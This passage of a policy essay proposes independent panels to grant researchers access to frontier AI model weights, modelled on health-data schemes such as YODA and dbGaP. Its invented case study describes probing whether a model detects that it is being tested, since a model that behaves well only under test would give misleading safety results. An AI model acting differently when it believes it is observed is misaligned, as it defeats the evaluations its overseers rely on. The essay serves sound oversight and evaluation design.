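YODA aims to decide within 30 days of receiving an application, and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving the signed agreement. Trial data lose little value if a company misses these targets, but a finding about an unreleased model may be useless after the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that independent evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

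For such cases, the panel would have to approve teams and methods before the model exists. For released models, it might allow ten working days for a familiar type of study and 30 days for a new one. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because the harm from a leak could be permanent. Instead, the panel should publish how long each stage took and who was responsible, including the time the developer spent on its own checks. IGARD never published such a breakdown, so nobody could settle the argument about who caused the delays. A standard contract would save more time, since universities' requests for changes held up many CSDR projects.

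NIH gives a rejected applicant a reason and a chance to resubmit, while UK Biobank reconsiders its own refusals. Neither process is enough when the data holder may want to exclude a critic. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed an independently reviewed appeals process for researchers whose accounts a developer suspends. A weights panel could extend this process to refusals. Three people from the reviewer pool who had no part in the first decision would check whether the panel had applied its published test fairly. A suspended team should stay out of the facility during its appeal, but the developer should preserve the team's work.

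### Checks after approval

Monitoring is the weakest part of most health schemes, because researchers work out of sight on their own copies of the data. A secure facility makes monitoring much easier, because the developer can log every command, provide the computers and control what leaves. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators' activity and physically separating them from operations unrelated to their work. But the same logs would let the developer follow a critical finding as it developed, and prepare a response or change the model before the team had finished.

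The developer's security staff should keep the logs away from the people who built the model. An output checker who answers to the panel should inspect files before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* mentions segregation of duties, a safeguard from other industries in which no single person controls a whole process. Here, the person who approved a project would never check its outputs.

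Access should expire after a year unless the team renews it, as at dbGaP, and a team that has not filed its report should not get an extension. YODA lets researchers return to the data for five years after a project to verify their published results, but not to start new analyses. For a similar period, a developer should keep the exact version of the model that a team studied, so that people can still check a disputed finding after the company retires the model.

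### An invented application

This example is invented, and the outcomes are guesses. A university team wants to find out whether a frontier model's internal activations show that it detects when it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its safety results will be misleading. The team would work for four months in a secure facility at the developer's offices.

The researchers would give the model 2,000 prompts, half from safety tests and half from ordinary use, and record its activations at each layer. For each layer they would then fit a formula, known as a linear probe:

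score = *d* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *d* is a list of numbers of the same length and *b* is a single number. The fitting procedure chooses *d* and *b* so that test prompts tend to score above zero and ordinary prompts below it. The team would then try the formula on prompts held back from the fitting. If the formula sorted 90% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%, the activations would contain information that separates tests from ordinary use.

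This would not yet prove that the model recognises tests, because test prompts may just be tidier than real requests, and the probe may be detecting the tidiness. The team could rewrite the tests in the untidy style of real requests and try again. It could also remove the direction *d* from the activations while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

If the model has 60 layers with 8,000 activations each, and the team records one list per layer for each prompt, the team will produce 960 million numbers. It needs to take only a small table of results out of the facility. A table with one row per layer would reveal how many layers the model has, and publishing *d* would reveal how wide a layer is. A developer may want to keep both secret. An output checker could ask the team to report results for ten evenly spaced depths instead and leave *d* in the facility.

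| | NHS type | dbGaP type | YODA type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A senior executive of the developer, on the advice of a mostly independent panel | A committee of the developer's employees | Outside academics, under a contract with the developer |
| Main test | Public benefit, need for the data and clear public information | Fit with the model's permitted uses | Clear purpose, new knowledge and data that can answer the question |
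| Likely result | Approval after changes | Quick approval for one year | Approval after revision |
| Public record | The panel's advice and reasons; a register entry if the executive approves | The team, its institution and a summary, if approved | The proposal, reviews, developer's check, decision and results |

In the NHS-type procedure, the developer's staff would find no precedent and send the request to the panel. Members would probably ask where the ordinary prompts came from. If the prompts were real users' messages, the panel might make its support conditional on the team writing its own prompts. It would also question any vague claim about benefits to the public. The executive could still reject the project. The minutes would show the panel's support, but a reader might have to infer the refusal from the lack of a register entry.

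Under a dbGaP-type procedure, a university official would first co-sign the request and confirm that the team met the rules. The developer's committee would then compare the study with the model's label. If the label allowed "safety research", the study would fit, and nobody would need to ask whether the probe was only detecting tidiness. If it allowed only "research on dangerous capabilities", the committee could turn the study down. At NIH, the label reflects what participants agreed to. Here the developer would write the label and employ everyone who applied it, so the procedure would offer almost no protection against a company that wanted to avoid the question.

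YODA-type reviewers would see the proposal without the team's names. They would ask whether the team could answer its question through the public interface, and conclude that it could not, because the interface does not show activations. A good reviewer would notice the problem with tidy prompts and ask for the rewritten tests. If the reviewers could not judge the method, they would call in experts with no ties to the developer or the reviewing body. The developer would check that it could supply the activations and mention any similar study of its own. The reviewers' approval would then be final.

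Two parts of YODA's procedure would need to change. Posting the full proposal immediately could expose the test prompts, and later models might learn them from the web, so the panel should withhold the prompts until they are no longer in use. Blind reviewers also cannot judge whether a team member is a security risk, so someone else would have to vet the researchers after the scientific review, under published criteria. With those changes, the YODA-type procedure looks like the best starting point, because it is the only one that prevents a developer from rejecting a study whose results the developer fears.

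### Would a panel be too slow?

Developers replace models within months, so a panel as slow as CSDR would often grant access to a model that had recently stopped being one of the most advanced.

YODA's targets would be more workable. If both sides signed the contract at once, a team would start after about 60 days. METR's work on Claude Opus 4.6 and its evaluation of Opus 5.5 were 194 days apart, which would leave the team more than four months for research. Standing approval for known teams and methods could shorten the wait further. Some NIH committees have taken only one to three business days to decide.

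Researchers can reuse a method on the next model, but they can't assume that the findings still apply. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that evaluators must reassess a model when the developer deploys an updated version. The university team might therefore have to repeat its study on each release. That is a reason to make repeat approval quick, but it also means that some results will always concern a model that has since been updated. The objection is hardest to answer for a new kind of study on a model that is weeks from launch, because a panel that reviewed the request properly would probably not finish in time.

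### Could it judge security risk?

A panel of academics and lay members could not tell whether a foreign intelligence service could break into a facility. Health committees seldom have to make that kind of judgement. NIH, for example, relies on a fixed computer security standard. Specialists could certify a weights facility against a similar standard, leaving the panel to judge why applicants want access and whether they need it.

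But the two kinds of judgement cannot be fully separated. Whether a results table reveals part of the model depends on the research design, as the example of the 60 layers shows, so at least one voting member should understand how people reconstruct models from their outputs. UK Biobank's Access Committee set policy for years while files could leave the platform unchecked, which is another reason for the panel not to leave security to others.

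No panel would reliably spot a spy with a good academic record. The facility has to be secure even if the panel approves one, which is another reason not to give researchers copies of the weights.

### Would developers give up the decision?

The features of these committees might not carry over to a panel for model weights. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* concedes that some companies may be unwilling to share the power to authorise access, even for ordinary accounts.

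Drug companies also had reasons to refuse, yet Johnson & Johnson handed over the decision on access, and Medtronic let outsiders test its implant when critics were already attacking it. Anthropic and OpenAI promised deeper access in September 2026, also under public pressure. They kept the right to choose the evaluators, but their promises show that a developer's position can change quickly when its own assurances are no longer enough. A developer could start by letting a panel decide on access to older models, where it has less to lose commercially, while keeping the security veto described above.

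Legislators could also require it. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California's law of September 2026 sets up a system for designating independent verifiers but does not oblige any developer to use one. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, neither law gives university researchers access to weights, but the Illinois law shows that a state can make developers accept outside scrutiny.

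Developers could still leave a voluntary panel, just as companies left CSDR and withdrew their trials. The contract should therefore run for several years and let approved projects finish if the developer leaves.

### Would approval mislead the public?

A developer could advertise that an independent panel had approved research on its model, and many people would take this to mean the model was safe. But the panel would only have decided that a study could go ahead. In the invented case, it would have approved the study before anyone knew whether the model recognised tests.

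Kalkar and colleagues recommend that an evaluator's finding apply only to the version, uses and conditions examined, not to a developer or its products in general. A panel could attach a similar statement to each approval and forbid developers from using approvals in advertising. It should also require teams to report their results even if no journal publishes them, as YODA does, so that the public sees more than the striking results.

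A less obvious danger is that the conditions of access could skew what researchers choose to study. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a concern that these conditions favour fast, quantitative methods over slower work on how people and institutions use AI. A facility that offers four months with a model's activations would attract projects that fit those terms. Dozens of approved studies could then make scrutiny look thorough while leaving important risks unexamined.

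The panel could reduce this danger by publishing, for each model, the topics on its list of permitted purposes that no outside team had studied. Some readers would still mistake approval for a safety certificate. Readers can already make the same mistake when developers announce assessments by evaluators the developers chose. They currently have no list of refused requests to compare with those announcements.
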